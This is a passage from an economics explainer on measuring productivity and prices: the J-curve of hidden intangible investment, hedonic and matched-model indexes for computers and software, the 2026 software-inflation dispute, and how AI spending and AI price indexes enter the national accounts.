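Brynjolfsson and colleagues' method counts the value of market power as hidden capital, as does the calculation for the mattress maker. Suppose $7 of the $10 that investors pay for each dollar of software reflects monopoly profit. Hidden investment is then $2 per recorded dollar rather than $9, and the 12.4 per cent correction for software falls to about 3 per cent. This matters most in the United States, where some of the largest listed companies own a lot of software and also dominate their markets.

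Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly address whether market power explains their multipliers. If market power raised the value of all capital, a dollar of ordinary assets should also be worth more than a dollar, and it is not. Comparing each company with its own past, which removes the effect of any constant advantage, still gives an R&D multiplier of about two. But neither check rules out market power that grows along with a company's software, and they lacked the data to run either check on software. They repeated the software and hardware calculations with multipliers of $5, $3 and $2. The level of the correction is therefore less certain than its timing, which depends mainly on when firms' recorded investment grew quickly.

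Even the timing is uncertain if the multiplier changes. Suppose recorded software investment grows by 5 per cent in a year while the multiplier falls from 10 to 9.5, perhaps because software has become easier to install. Hidden investment per recorded dollar falls from $9 to $8.50, and total hidden investment falls by almost 1 per cent. An analyst who kept the multiplier at 10 would instead estimate that hidden investment grew by 5 per cent. Trying several fixed multipliers does not solve this problem, because each calculation still applies one number to decades in which software changed from mainframe programs to phone apps. A share price boom would raise the estimated multiplier.

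### Can the J-curve be proved wrong?

If productivity is weak after a new technology arrives, supporters of the J-curve can say that firms are still investing, and if it is strong, that the investment has begun to produce returns. Without a prediction of when one phase should give way to the other, they can use the theory to explain away any disappointing result.

Past cases are little help in predicting when productivity gains will arrive. Syverson points out that more than half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, 30 years after engineers had standardised alternating-current systems. In TechTalks' *AI's J-curve and upcoming productivity boom* (2022), Brynjolfsson attributes the delay to the time firms need to reinvent their organisations and develop new processes. That is a reason to expect a delay, but not a way to predict its length. We would also expect a delay without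 any hidden investment. Steam, for example, contributed little to British growth for decades simply because it was a small part of the economy.

The sign of the J-curve correction depends on recorded investment, so the correction does not always help explain weak productivity growth. American productivity growth slowed after 2004, when firms were spending heavily on digital technology. Syverson reports that the corrected figures show an even larger slowdown, at least up to 2018, although the 2018 version of the paper had suggested that the J-curve might account for part of it. Unrecorded investment can explain a slowdown only if TFP growth became more understated at about the time it slowed, but the corrected figures indicate that the understatement was greater before 2004 than afterwards.

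Bounfour and colleagues say official figures may exaggerate the productivity slowdown of the 2010s. Their data begin in 2006, so they cannot show whether the error in the American figures was larger or smaller before the slowdown.

In their 2018 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether unmeasured investment in AI could explain the slowdown. American GDP grew by 0.55 percentage points a year less in 2010–17 than in 2000–07, a difference of $107 billion in one year. Recorded corporate investment in AI was $26–39 billion in 2016, so filling the gap would take another $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each recorded dollar. They thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI investment was far smaller. Explaining the whole slowdown would be harder still, because hidden investment that stays at $107 billion a year lowers measured GDP every year but reduces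 its growth only in the first. To hold growth down by 0.55 points for seven years, hidden investment would have to rise by about 0.55 per cent of GDP every year, reaching nearly 4 per cent of GDP by the end.

The theory also predicts that the understatement will eventually reverse. If firms invest sensibly, the hidden assets should in time earn enough to cover their cost, and these earnings will appear in measured TFP. The reversal seems to have started for hardware. For the United States as a whole, Bounfour and colleagues find understatement in almost every year from 2006 to 2020, so their figures show the dip of the J-curve but not yet the rise. They see a sign of the rise in official figures for output per hour, which grew by 2.1 per cent a year from late 2019, up from 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. This is weak support, because output per hour is not TFP and their own estimates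 stop in 2020.

Some of the early losses may never reverse. TFP fell at older American factories that adopted AI, partly because they dropped management routines that had worked well. Output lost to a failed project or an abandoned good routine does not build an asset, so counting it as investment would misclassify a real fall in productivity as a measurement error. A stronger test would measure spending on training and reorganisation directly, as the Belgian study did, and use it to predict which companies' measured TFP should recover and when.

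## How much do technology prices change the result?

A design studio buys a new computer every year for $1,000, and this year's model runs twice as fast as last year's. A statistician who treats the two models as the same product will miss the improvement. One who counts the new computer as two old ones will record that the price has halved and real investment has doubled.

The studio's designers spend part of the day waiting for the computer and the rest thinking, so a computer twice as fast is worth more to them than the old one, but probably not twice as much. Price statisticians have to estimate how much more it is worth.

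### Following the same model

A matched-model index compares prices only for products that are identical in both periods:

1. Choose a sample of models on sale in January.
2. Record the prices of the same models in February.
3. Average the price changes to get the change in the index.
4. When a model disappears, choose a replacement and follow its price from then on.

Suppose the faster computer arrives in February at $1,000. Shops cut the price of the old model from $1,000 to $667 to sell their remaining stock, and the index falls by a third. The price cut shows that buyers value the new computer at 1.5 times the old one, even if statisticians haven't measured its speed.

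This works only if competition pushes down the prices of old versions, as Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain in their Federal Reserve Board paper, *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*. If shops sell their last old computer in January, there is no price cut to record, and the index misses the improvement.

### Pricing the features

A hedonic index estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a product. It doesn't need the old computer to stay on sale:

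1. Collect the prices and specifications of many computers on sale at the same time.
2. Estimate an equation such as log(price) = a + b × log(speed) + c × log(memory).
3. Use the equation to value the difference between the old and new models. If b is 0.585, doubling the speed raises the price by 50 per cent, because 2 to the power of 0.585 is 1.5.
4. Divide the new price by this quality factor. The new computer costs $1,000 ÷ 1.5 = $667 in terms of the old one, so the index falls by a third.

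The two methods agree here because the example assumes that buyers behave the same way in both. In practice, hedonic estimates can be wrong when the data leave out a feature. If faster computers also have better screens and the equation omits screens, the estimated value of speed will include the value of the better screens.

Hedonic indexes also take a lot of data and staff time, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses them selectively. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* that the agency applies hedonic adjustments to 36 of the 273 basic items in its consumer price index (CPI). In its producer price indexes (PPIs), which measure the prices domestic producers receive, it adjusts only three narrow categories: computers, microprocessors and broadband. Most deflators for manufacturers' output come from the PPIs.

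### Why software is harder to price

Price changes for custom software are hard to measure. When a hospital commissions a scheduling system that no other hospital will buy, there is no second sale to compare with the first, and no list of features like speed and memory that would explain the price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no price index for custom software. According to Byrne and Corrado, custom and own-account software made up about two-thirds of American software investment in 2014, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated their prices partly from those of packaged software.

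Packaged programs do have prices, but new versions replace old ones. Fleming (2024) describes the official procedure in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*. When a new version differs a lot from the old one, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks the publisher for the cost of developing the improvements and divides it by the number of licences sold for the previous version. Suppose a publisher spends $2 million on improvements, has sold 100,000 licences and raises the price from $200 to $210. The improvements cost $20 per licence, so the adjusted price is $190 and the index falls by 5 per cent. A feature that costs little to develop therefore barely lowers the index, even if it saves users hours every week.

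BEA lowers the packaged-software index by a further 3.192 per cent a year, based on past differences between hedonic and matched-model indexes. Because this adjustment is fixed, it cannot reflect changes in how fast software is improving.

Subscriptions and bundles add to the problem. Suppose the publisher of a $10-a-month office suite adds an AI assistant and raises the price to $13. If customers can no longer buy the old version at a discount, a matched-model index records inflation of 30 per cent. Some of the increase may pay for a better product. Barbarino and colleagues add that some may pay for greater use, since every question to the assistant uses the publisher's computing time. But a customer who never wanted the assistant pays 30 per cent more for the same thing.

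### How much the official indexes miss

Byrne and Corrado compared official price indexes with indexes they built from more detailed research.

| Price change in 2004–14, per cent a year | Official index | Research index |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | −10.7 | −26.1 |
| Computer storage | −4.7 | −26.1 |
| Personal computers | −9.6 | −23.7 |
| Packaged software | −2.5 | −7.0 |

Part of the difference for software comes from systems software, such as operating systems and databases, which made up about 47 per cent of domestic software product sales in 2013–14. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects systems software prices but does not publish them separately, so BEA relied on the index for application software, such as word processors. Byrne and Corrado worked out the missing prices from the published totals and found that they had been falling much faster than that index. They had less evidence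 on business applications, because most earlier research had studied programs for personal computers.

Custom and own-account software probably fell in price more slowly than packaged software. Fleming cites Byrne and Corrado's estimate that prices for all software investment fell by 4.1 per cent a year in 2008–14. The official index fell by 1.8 per cent a year, but over a longer period, 2007–22.

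Fleming's own estimate of the error is larger, at 4.4 percentage points a year. The official index fell by 2.0 per cent a year in 2015–21, and Fleming calculates that it should have fallen by 6.4 per cent. Correcting the error would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to GDP growth and raise software's share of real business investment in 2021 from about a fifth to about a quarter.

Fleming calculates this estimate from input prices and productivity rather than from the prices of programs. The method treats a company's IT department as a producer whose inputs include programmers, cloud services, open-source code and software from other firms. The growth in the price of its output is the average growth in the prices of those inputs, minus the growth in the department's productivity. The result therefore depends on how well Fleming measures that productivity. Software makes up only about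 half of the department's resources, and the estimate covers all of them, so cheaper computing accounts for some of the 4.4 points.

### Renting computers instead of buying them

Cloud computing gives economists another way to check hardware prices. A company that rents computing power from Amazon is paying the user cost of Amazon's servers plus a margin. If the return, the depreciation rate and the margin stay the same, the rent should fall as fast as the price of servers.

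Byrne and Corrado cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2011 that running a basic internet application had cost about $150,000 a month at the first cloud company in 2000 and now cost about $1,500 at Amazon. That is a fall of roughly a third a year. Rents for computing can fall faster than equipment prices while a half-empty data centre fills up, but not indefinitely, so they could hardly have fallen this quickly if server prices were falling by only 11 per cent a year, as the official index showed.

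Andreessen's comparison includes the saving from switching to a cheaper provider. In *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2018) built hedonic indexes from Amazon's prices alone, so their indexes exclude what customers saved by moving to Amazon. They found average declines of about 7 per cent a year for computing and 17 per cent for storage over 2009–16, with faster declines once Microsoft and Google began to compete on price.

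When one business rents computing from another, an error in the measured price mostly cancels out in aggregate TFP. If that price is too high, the cloud provider's measured output is too low, and so are its customers' measured inputs. The provider then looks less productive than it is, and its customers look more productive.

### What faster price declines do to TFP

Errors in the prices of investment goods do not cancel in this way. Suppose software investment is 3.5 per cent of an economy's output and software capital earns 6 per cent of its income. The official index shows software prices falling by 2 per cent a year, but they are really falling by 6 per cent. If all the software is made at home, the correction has these long-run effects:

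1. Real software investment grows 4 points faster, which adds 0.035 × 4 = 0.14 percentage points a year to output growth.
2. Hours worked have not changed, so labour productivity growth also rises by 0.14 points.
3. The software stock grows 4 points faster too, which adds 0.06 × 4 = 0.24 points to the contribution of capital.
4. TFP growth changes by 0.14 − 0.24 = −0.10 points.

If official labour productivity growth were 2.0 per cent a year and official TFP growth 0.9, the corrected rates would be about 2.1 and 0.8. The official figures understate how efficient software makers are, and correcting this adds 0.14 points to aggregate TFP growth. They also understate how much capital software users have, and correcting this subtracts 0.24 points because the users' output is unchanged. The two effects would cancel only if software's share of income equalled its share of output.

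The result changes if the country imports its software. Correcting the software price then raises real investment and real imports by the same amount, so measured output does not change, but measured capital still rises.

| Effect of the correction, percentage points a year | Output and labour productivity | Contribution of capital | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, all made at home | +0.14 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
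| Investment, half imported | +0.07 | +0.24 | −0.17 |
| Investment, all imported | 0 | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Sold to households, all made at home | +0.14 | 0 | +0.14 |

The last row covers games and other software that households buy. They count as output but not as business capital, so correcting their price raises TFP by the full 0.14 points.

If the price error is new, correcting it at first raises measured TFP growth, because the corrected prices raise investment growth immediately but raise the growth of the capital stock only gradually. With depreciation of a third a year, 4 points of extra investment growth add only about 1.3 points to the growth of the stock in the first year and 2.3 in the second. The correction therefore raises TFP growth by about 0.06 points in the first year, barely changes it in the second and lowers it from the third.

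If software prices are falling faster than official figures show, output growth and software's contribution to it are higher than measured, but TFP growth is often lower.

### Consumer prices and producer prices

Atalay and colleagues tested official deflators by comparing two government price indexes for similar goods. Between 1997 and 2023, television prices fell by 15.4 per cent a year in the consumer data, while the deflator for American makers of audio and video equipment, a somewhat broader group, fell by only 1.1 per cent. Across durable goods, prices rose 2.6 percentage points a year faster in producer and import data than in consumer data. Atalay and colleagues think this is mainly because the consumer indexes capture more of the improvement in quality.

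Manufacturers buy parts from one another, so the same errors affect their inputs. Suppose the deflators overstate price growth by 6 points a year for an electronics maker's products and by 5 points for its parts, which cost 40 per cent of its revenue. Its measured TFP growth is then too low by 6 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points. Atalay and colleagues use input-output tables to make this adjustment for every industry, and estimate the following errors for 1997–2023.

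| Industry | Error in official TFP growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | −5.8 |
| All durable goods | −1.7 |
| Non-durable goods | −0.4 |
| All manufacturing | −0.8 |
| Outside manufacturing | +0.1 |

According to official figures, manufacturing TFP fell slightly between 2009 and 2023. The corrected figures show growth of 0.6 per cent a year.

Atalay and colleagues acknowledge that the consumer price indexes could be the faulty ones, though the few detailed studies of producer price indexes also find that those indexes miss improvements. Prices might also have fallen faster for consumer phones than for business networking equipment, but the results hold up in industries that sell mainly to households.

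Atalay and colleagues assume no error in the cost of capital, which is a more important limitation for aggregate TFP. If computers are cheaper than the deflators show, the banks and shops that buy them have more capital than the accounts record. Including that capital would lower their TFP growth, as in the software example, so the +0.1 figure for industries outside manufacturing is probably too small.

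### Do bad prices explain the slowdown after 2004?

American productivity growth slowed after 2004, as smartphones and social media were spreading. Some economists and technology executives suspected that statisticians were missing the gains. Faulty prices or unrecorded investment can explain the slowdown only if the resulting error grew at about the same time.

Byrne and Corrado's indexes show that it did grow for some products. The table gives the difference between the official and research indexes.

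| Understatement of price declines, percentage points a year | 1994–2000 | 2008–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 3.6 | 17.2 |
| Personal computers | 7.8 | 14.7 |
| Computer storage | 39.7 | 19.4 |
| Packaged software | 5.3 | 4.4 |

The figures for servers and personal computers support the idea that mismeasurement explains some of the slowdown, but those for storage and software do not. The effect on output also depends on how much of each product the country makes. If domestic computer production is 1 per cent of output and the price error is 4 percentage points, measured output growth is too low by 0.04 points. If production moves abroad and falls to 0.25 per cent of output, the error must be 16 points to have the same effect.

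*Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) finds that price measures for some IT products had become less accurate, but that the United States was making much less of this equipment. Correcting the prices therefore adds more to labour productivity growth in 1995–2004 than afterwards, which makes the measured slowdown slightly larger. The effect on TFP is smaller because the corrections also raise capital input.

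Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that American output would have been about $3 trillion higher by 2015 if labour productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace. If mismeasurement explains the slowdown, official figures must have missed that much output. Published estimates of what consumers gain from internet-based technologies are far smaller. To account for even a modest part of the missing output, the industries that make and service digital technology would need to have grown several times as fast as the official figures show.

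Syverson also found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger in countries that made or used a lot of IT. This is weaker evidence than the $3 trillion calculation, because people in most rich countries use the same phones and websites, regardless of how much IT appears in their national accounts.

Price errors can also arise outside IT. When a product disappears, statisticians often assume that its price would have changed like those of the products that remain. This assumption misses the improvement when a product disappears because a rival has brought out something better, as often happens. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) estimates the missing growth from changes in market share. Suppose a 1 per cent advantage in value for money raises a seller's relative revenue by 3 per cent. If surviving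 sellers lose 1.5 per cent of their market share to newcomers in a year, inflation measured from the survivors' prices is about 0.5 percentage points too high.

Aghion and colleagues used the shares of new and surviving workplaces to estimate that American growth was understated by about half a percentage point a year from 1983 to 2013. New workplaces are a rough proxy for new products, since a chain may open a branch without selling anything new. The estimated missing growth is large, but it did not rise much after 2005, so it explains little of the slowdown.

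Atalay and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for manufacturing, where TFP growth slowed sharply after 2009. For durable goods, the official figures understated TFP growth by 1.9 percentage points a year in 1997–2009 and by 1.5 points in 2009–23. Correcting the figures raises manufacturing TFP growth in both periods, but the corrected rate still falls from 2.3 per cent a year to 0.6 per cent.

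These studies make it unlikely that bad prices caused most of the slowdown. They do not show that official growth rates are accurate.

### Free digital services

A free map app can save a family an hour on a long drive. GDP counts the advertising that pays for the app, but not the hour saved. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf argue that most such gains come from people using their own time better, outside the market. These gains make people better off without raising what businesses produce from paid labour and capital, so leaving them out of market-sector TFP is not an error.

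The same app can raise measured TFP when a business uses it. If couriers find addresses faster and deliver 5 per cent more parcels in the same hours, the extra deliveries count as ordinary output and appear in the statistics even if the app has no price.

Free services are harder to classify when they replace something people used to buy. A family with a smartphone no longer pays for film and prints, so recorded spending on photography falls. But the phone maker produced and sold the camera, so a good deflator would count a better camera as an increase in real phone output. If the deflator misses that improvement, the price error affects measured TFP. The pleasure of sharing photos on a free website, however, is part of welfare. Economists can estimate its value by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up the website for a month, but adding that value to output would mean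 measuring something other than market production.

### The 2026 dispute over software inflation

After consumer software prices had fallen by about 5 per cent a year for decades, the official index rose by about 20 per cent from November 2025 to March 2026, an annual rate of 73 per cent. Barbarino and colleagues calculated that software added 0.66 percentage points to core inflation, which excludes food and energy and was 4.38 per cent at an annual rate over those months. They suspected that measurement error accounted for a quarter to well over half of software's contribution.

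BEA's price index for consumer spending takes its software prices from a CPI category that includes flash drives and blank discs, which BEA's own software category does not. The average price of the 20 best-selling flash drives had risen by about 70 per cent since November because data centres were buying up memory chips. These prices also have far more weight in BEA's index, where software is 1.2 per cent of core spending, than in the core CPI, where the category is only 0.035 per cent.

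Neither agency adjusts consumer software for quality, so Barbarino and colleagues tried a rough adjustment. They compared successive AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 117 benchmark results and found an average improvement of 39.4 per cent between November and March. They assumed that a quarter or a half of this improvement reached consumer software.

| | Software price change, annual rate | Contribution to core inflation, percentage points |
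|---|---|---|
| Official index | +73% | 0.66 |
| Without the contribution of flash drives and discs | +52% | 0.50 |
| Also adjusted for a quarter of the AI improvement | +22% | 0.24 |
| Also adjusted for half of the AI improvement | +1% | 0.01 |

The correction for flash drives and discs looks too large. Barbarino and colleagues give them a weight of 30 per cent and estimate that their prices rose at an annual rate of 71 per cent, which implies a rate of 74 per cent for software. An index of software alone would therefore have risen about as fast as the official one. Barbarino and colleagues get 52 per cent because they remove the discs and drives without reassigning their weight to software, which treats 30 per cent of the category as having no inflation.

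The case for an error therefore depends mostly on the quality adjustment. Adjusting software alone for a quarter of the AI improvement would reduce its contribution from 0.66 to about 0.33 points. But a model that scores 39 per cent higher on a test is not necessarily worth 39 per cent more to someone writing a letter. Price indexes for AI models have the same problem. Barbarino and colleagues describe the benchmark gains as a likely upper bound on the improvement in consumer software.

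BEA has since changed the index. Its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced that the new index would combine the CPI for software with producer prices for games and for hosting and related services. BEA released the revised accounts on 30 September (*Information on 2026 Annual Updates*). The new index better matches what consumers buy in this category, but the change does not add a quality adjustment for AI features.

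Part of the increase in technology prices is real. The CPI for software and accessories rose by a record 17 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to Charles Schwab (2026), and Associated Press' *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026) reports that investment in data centres has made memory chips and processors more expensive. The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026), citing a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that prices for a broader group, video and information processing equipment, fell by 6.5 per cent a year in 2015–19 but were up 12.2 per cent through July 2026.

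A shortage like this also makes it harder to infer productivity from prices. Oliner and Sichel concluded from falling chip prices in the 1990s that chip makers were becoming more efficient. The same reasoning applied to 2026, without allowing for chip makers' higher profits, would suggest that they had become less efficient, even if every factory was producing more chips from the same inputs.

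## Where does AI appear in the national accounts?

The national accounts have no spending category for AI, so a country's AI spending is scattered across equipment, software, research and everyday running costs. They also have no price index for AI, although they have flawed ones for computers and software.

### Four payments

Suppose a cloud company fills a data centre with $100 million of chips. An AI laboratory rents some of them to train a model. An insurer then pays to use the model for handling claims, and its staff spend months redesigning the claims department around it.

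The AI chips a cloud company buys will work for several years, so statisticians count them as investment in equipment. The chips add to measured capital input once they are installed, so the company's TFP falls if they sit idle for lack of customers.

Suppose an AI laboratory spends $50 million training a model, with $20 million going to researchers' pay and $30 million to rented computing. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis treats the R&D behind AI, and software that contains AI, as capital spending (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025, *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*). The model therefore counts as a $50 million asset that the laboratory has made for itself. The laboratory's value added is $20 million after subtracting the rented computing, and the other $30 million is value added by the cloud company and its suppliers. Because the asset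 is valued at cost, as in-house software is, a fall in training costs can look like a fall in investment.

How much of the training run's cost BEA counts depends on the data it uses. It estimates most R&D from surveys of company spending, which can include rented computing. For software that firms write for their own use, it roughly doubles staff pay to cover other costs. If a model took $5 million in staff costs and $45 million in computing, this second method would record about $10 million of the $50 million spent.

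The insurer's software sends requests to the model on the laboratory's computers through an application programming interface (API), and the insurer pays for each request. Highfill and colleagues give a similar case. A software designer pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The $25 is a current cost, so the AI provider has value added of $25, the designer has $75, and GDP rises by $100. If the AI made the designer more productive, the gain is part of the designer's profit, and the accounts don't show it separately.

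Redesigning the claims department is even less visible in the accounts. The insurer pays the same wages, and statisticians count the hours as labour input but record no asset. Brookings' *Counting AI* lists other work that firms mostly treat as a running cost, including libraries of prompts and systems for testing a model's answers. If the staff doing the redesign would otherwise have handled claims, recorded output falls, as at the start of the productivity J-curve.

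| Payment | Treatment | Value added | Payer's recorded capital | Measured TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Investment in equipment | GDP rises only by the part made at home | Rises by the full cost | Falls if the chips are idle at first |
| Training run | Investment in R&D or software | Rises by the cost of the run | Rises | Misses gains from cheaper training |
| API bill | Current cost | Counts at the provider, not the insurer | No change | Depends on what the insurer uses it for |
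| Staff time on redesign | Wages, with no asset | Falls if staff do less of their usual work | No change | Too low at first, too high later |

### Why BEA has no AI category

Highfill and colleagues at BEA do not regard AI as a type of asset. In their view, people pursue and apply AI by investing in other things, such as research, chip-making machinery and software. When a company buys a customer-service program that contains AI, the program's value includes the value of the AI.

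BEA's detailed tables cover thousands of products, including three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but none of the products is solely AI (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak 2026, *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*). BEA could build a satellite account for AI, as it has for tourism and the digital economy. It would choose the relevant products, estimate how much of each is AI, and use those shares to estimate AI's contribution to GDP and employment.

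The data for the middle step are poor. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips. A survey for 2019 found 2,590 American companies that spent money on AI research, but later surveys have not consistently included the question. One could also argue for either including or excluding the construction of data centres.

BEA's director, Arora (2026), announced in June that the bureau would publish experimental statistics that year on the size of the American AI economy, covering data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. In late November, BEA still listed them as planned for 2026. Searches for "artificial intelligence" may miss them, because an executive order of 29 September replaced that term with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

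According to *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025), the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard, introduces AI as a distinct asset, although valuing it remains difficult.

### Owning and renting

Suppose the insurer has sales of $100 million a year, spends $20 million on ordinary supplies and pays $10 million for AI through the API. Its value added is $70 million. If it instead owned an identical system with a user cost of $10 million a year, its value added would be $80 million, of which $10 million would be income from AI capital. The country's total value added is the same in both cases, because when the insurer rents, the $10 million is part of the provider's value added.

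The 2025 SNA changes when cloud hardware and software count as the user's assets. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, preliminary draft, April 2026) describes two changes. A long contract for dedicated cloud hardware is a financial lease, and counts as the user's investment, if the user bears the risk of operating the equipment. A software licence of a year or more is the licensee's asset, even if the program runs in the cloud.

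The length of a contract can therefore change GDP. If the software designer had spent the $25 on a two-year licence that counted as investment, GDP in the year of purchase would have been $125 instead of $100.

Paying for each request meets neither test. The insurer has no claim on particular machines, holds no long licence, and loses nothing if the machines stand idle. Even if it used the model every day for ten years, its payments would still be a current cost. Bontadini and colleagues regard this as the main way firms use AI, so the new rules leave most of the problem unsolved.

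They propose treating the bill as rent on a "shadow" stock of capital that the insurer uses but does not own:

API bill = user cost of AI capital × shadow stock

If AI capital has the 7 per cent return and 33 per cent depreciation used earlier for software, and its price falls by 38.5 per cent a year, as the draft estimates, each dollar of it must earn 78.5 cents a year. A bill of $10 million then implies a stock of about $12.7 million. The draft's main formula subtracts the fall in price instead of adding it, which would give 1.5 cents and a stock of $667 million. This looks like a sign error, since the derivation in the draft's footnote adds it.

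Bontadini and colleagues applied the idea to American industries outside software production by adding those industries' cloud payments to digital capital income. Before the adjustment, digital capital's share of total income had grown only modestly in these industries, and software producers accounted for most of the growth in the economy-wide share. The adjustment raised the share in the other industries appreciably. Rented technology therefore matters, but the cloud data don't separate AI from ordinary storage and computing.

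### Does renting distort TFP?

Recording the API bill as a current cost lowers the insurer's measured TFP by reducing value added, but raises it by leaving out capital input. Bontadini and colleagues expect the first effect to be larger while AI use is growing quickly.

Judging by the insurer's figures, the effects can cancel. Suppose the insurer uses twice as much AI next year at the same price, which costs an extra $10 million, and its sales also rise by $10 million. Recorded value added stays at $70 million, and staff and equipment stay the same, so TFP does not change. If statisticians treated the AI as capital, value added and inputs would both rise from $80 million to $90 million, and TFP would again not change.

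When AI is treated as capital, output per hour rises by 12.5 per cent because of capital deepening, but it does not rise when AI is treated as a current cost. The draft bases its conclusion about TFP on a formula that multiplies the AI bill's share of value added by the ratio of gross output to value added, which appears to scale the bill up twice.

The bias is real when the insurer uses the service to build something that lasts, such as a version of the model trained on its own claims. Bontadini and colleagues would count that part of the bill as a cost of the insurer's own investment, which existing rules allow. But one invoice can cover both work on current claims and training for next year's model, and a statistician who sees only the total cannot separate the two.

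### Two price indexes for AI

Measuring how fast real AI use is growing requires a price index. Providers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text about three-quarters of a word. A token from a better model is worth more, so the index has to adjust for quality.

Bontadini and colleagues collected the launch prices of 21 leading models from March 2023 to March 2026. They averaged each model's prices for input and output tokens, divided the result by a score for the model's capabilities, and fitted a trend. They gave 13 mainstream models full weight and six expensive ones a quarter of that weight, and left out the other two. Adjusted for capability, prices fell by an estimated 38.5 per cent a year. With only 19 models in the estimate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the annual fall runs from 13.7 to 56.2 per cent.

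In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) grouped models into fixed performance tiers and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each. A new tier enters their index only in the month after it appears, so the arrival of a better, more expensive model does not itself raise the index. The price per token fell by about 97 per cent a year. The price per answer fell more slowly, by 94 per cent a year, because newer models write longer answers. On benchmark questions, answer length grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year.

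They also estimate that American spending on AI computing rose by 142 per cent in 2025, from $90 billion to $219 billion. They worked out from data centres' electricity use how many hours each type of chip had run, then multiplied the hours by rental rates. Dividing the growth in spending by the change in price gives real growth:

| Price index | Price change, per cent a year | Growth in real AI services |
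|---|---|---|
| No price change | 0 | 2.4-fold |
| Bontadini and colleagues, tokens only | −24.5 | 3.2-fold |
| Bontadini and colleagues, adjusted for capability | −38.5 | 3.9-fold |
| Ends of its confidence interval | −13.7 and −56.2 | 2.8-fold and 5.5-fold |
| Korinek and McKelvey | −94 | About 40-fold |

The same spending therefore produces either a fourfold or a fortyfold rise. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that physical computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, so most of the fortyfold rise comes from their estimate of how much more each unit of computing can do.

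The two indexes track the prices that different customers pay. Suppose last year's best model scored 130 and cost $10 per million tokens. This year a small model also scores 130 and costs 60 cents, while the new best model scores 145 and costs $10. A customer who needs a score of 130 and always switches to the cheapest supplier pays 94 per cent less. A customer who always buys the best model pays the same price for a higher score, so the price per point falls by 10 per cent.

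Differences in how the two methods treat cheap new models widen the gap. Bontadini and colleagues left out R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek launched in January 2025 at $1.37 per million tokens, because they regarded its price as a strategy for entering the market. Korinek and McKelvey designed their method to follow such price cuts. They assume that customers switch as soon as a cheaper model reaches the same tier, although many stay with a supplier they know. An index for national accounts would need to weight models by customer spending.

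As with other computing that businesses rent, the choice of price index barely affects aggregate TFP but shifts TFP growth between industries. If businesses' AI bills equal 0.1 per cent of the economy's value added, using the faster price decline instead of the slower one would raise AI providers' contribution to TFP growth by about 0.2 percentage points and lower their customers' contribution by about as much.

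### Can a price be divided by a benchmark score?

Bontadini and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Zero does not represent a model with no capabilities, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

Dividing a model's price by its Epoch score is not a valid adjustment for quality, because the result depends on where Epoch chose to set the scale. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If both cost $20, dividing by these scores makes GPT-5 13 per cent cheaper. If Epoch had instead set them at 30 and 50, GPT-5 would come out 40 per cent cheaper, even though the models, their prices and the 20-point gap were the same. Temperature scales have the same problem. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm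 as one at 10°C, since in Fahrenheit the two are 68° and 50°.

A hedonic equation would avoid this by estimating how much more buyers pay for each extra point, an amount that does not depend on where the scale starts. Fixed tiers also avoid it because they depend only on whether a model reaches a given tier.

Dividing by the score probably captures too little of the improvement. With Korinek and McKelvey's correction for longer answers, Bontadini and colleagues' 38.5 per cent fall would become a rise of 35 per cent a year (0.615 × 2.2 = 1.35), but few customers would have moved to the new models if they were getting a steadily worse deal.

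The published figures are also inconsistent. Bontadini and colleagues report that the price of a million tokens fell from $45 to $21 over the three years, or to about $8 after adjusting for capability, but the $21 and $8 figures correspond to different models. GPT-5.4 Pro cost $21, and its adjusted index value of 25.1 gives an adjusted price of about $11 (0.251 × $45). The $8 figure matches the index value for Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $15. The fitted trend ends at about $5, lower than either adjusted price.

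The scores behind the index also don't match the stated scale. Dividing the unadjusted index values by the adjusted ones implies that GPT-5 scored 30 per cent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their scores on that scale, 150 and 130, differ by only 15 per cent. The confidence interval doesn't account for any of these problems, so the 38.5 per cent figure is better read as an illustration of the method than as an estimate of AI prices.

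### An economy made of AI

Korinek and McKelvey use their estimates to calculate what they call "AI GDP". They imagine that all data centres and AI research sit on an island that buys electricity and human labour from the rest of the economy and sells AI services to it. Training a model counts as investment by the island. Buying chips does too, but the chips are imported, so they add nothing to the island's GDP.

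| AI GDP in 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
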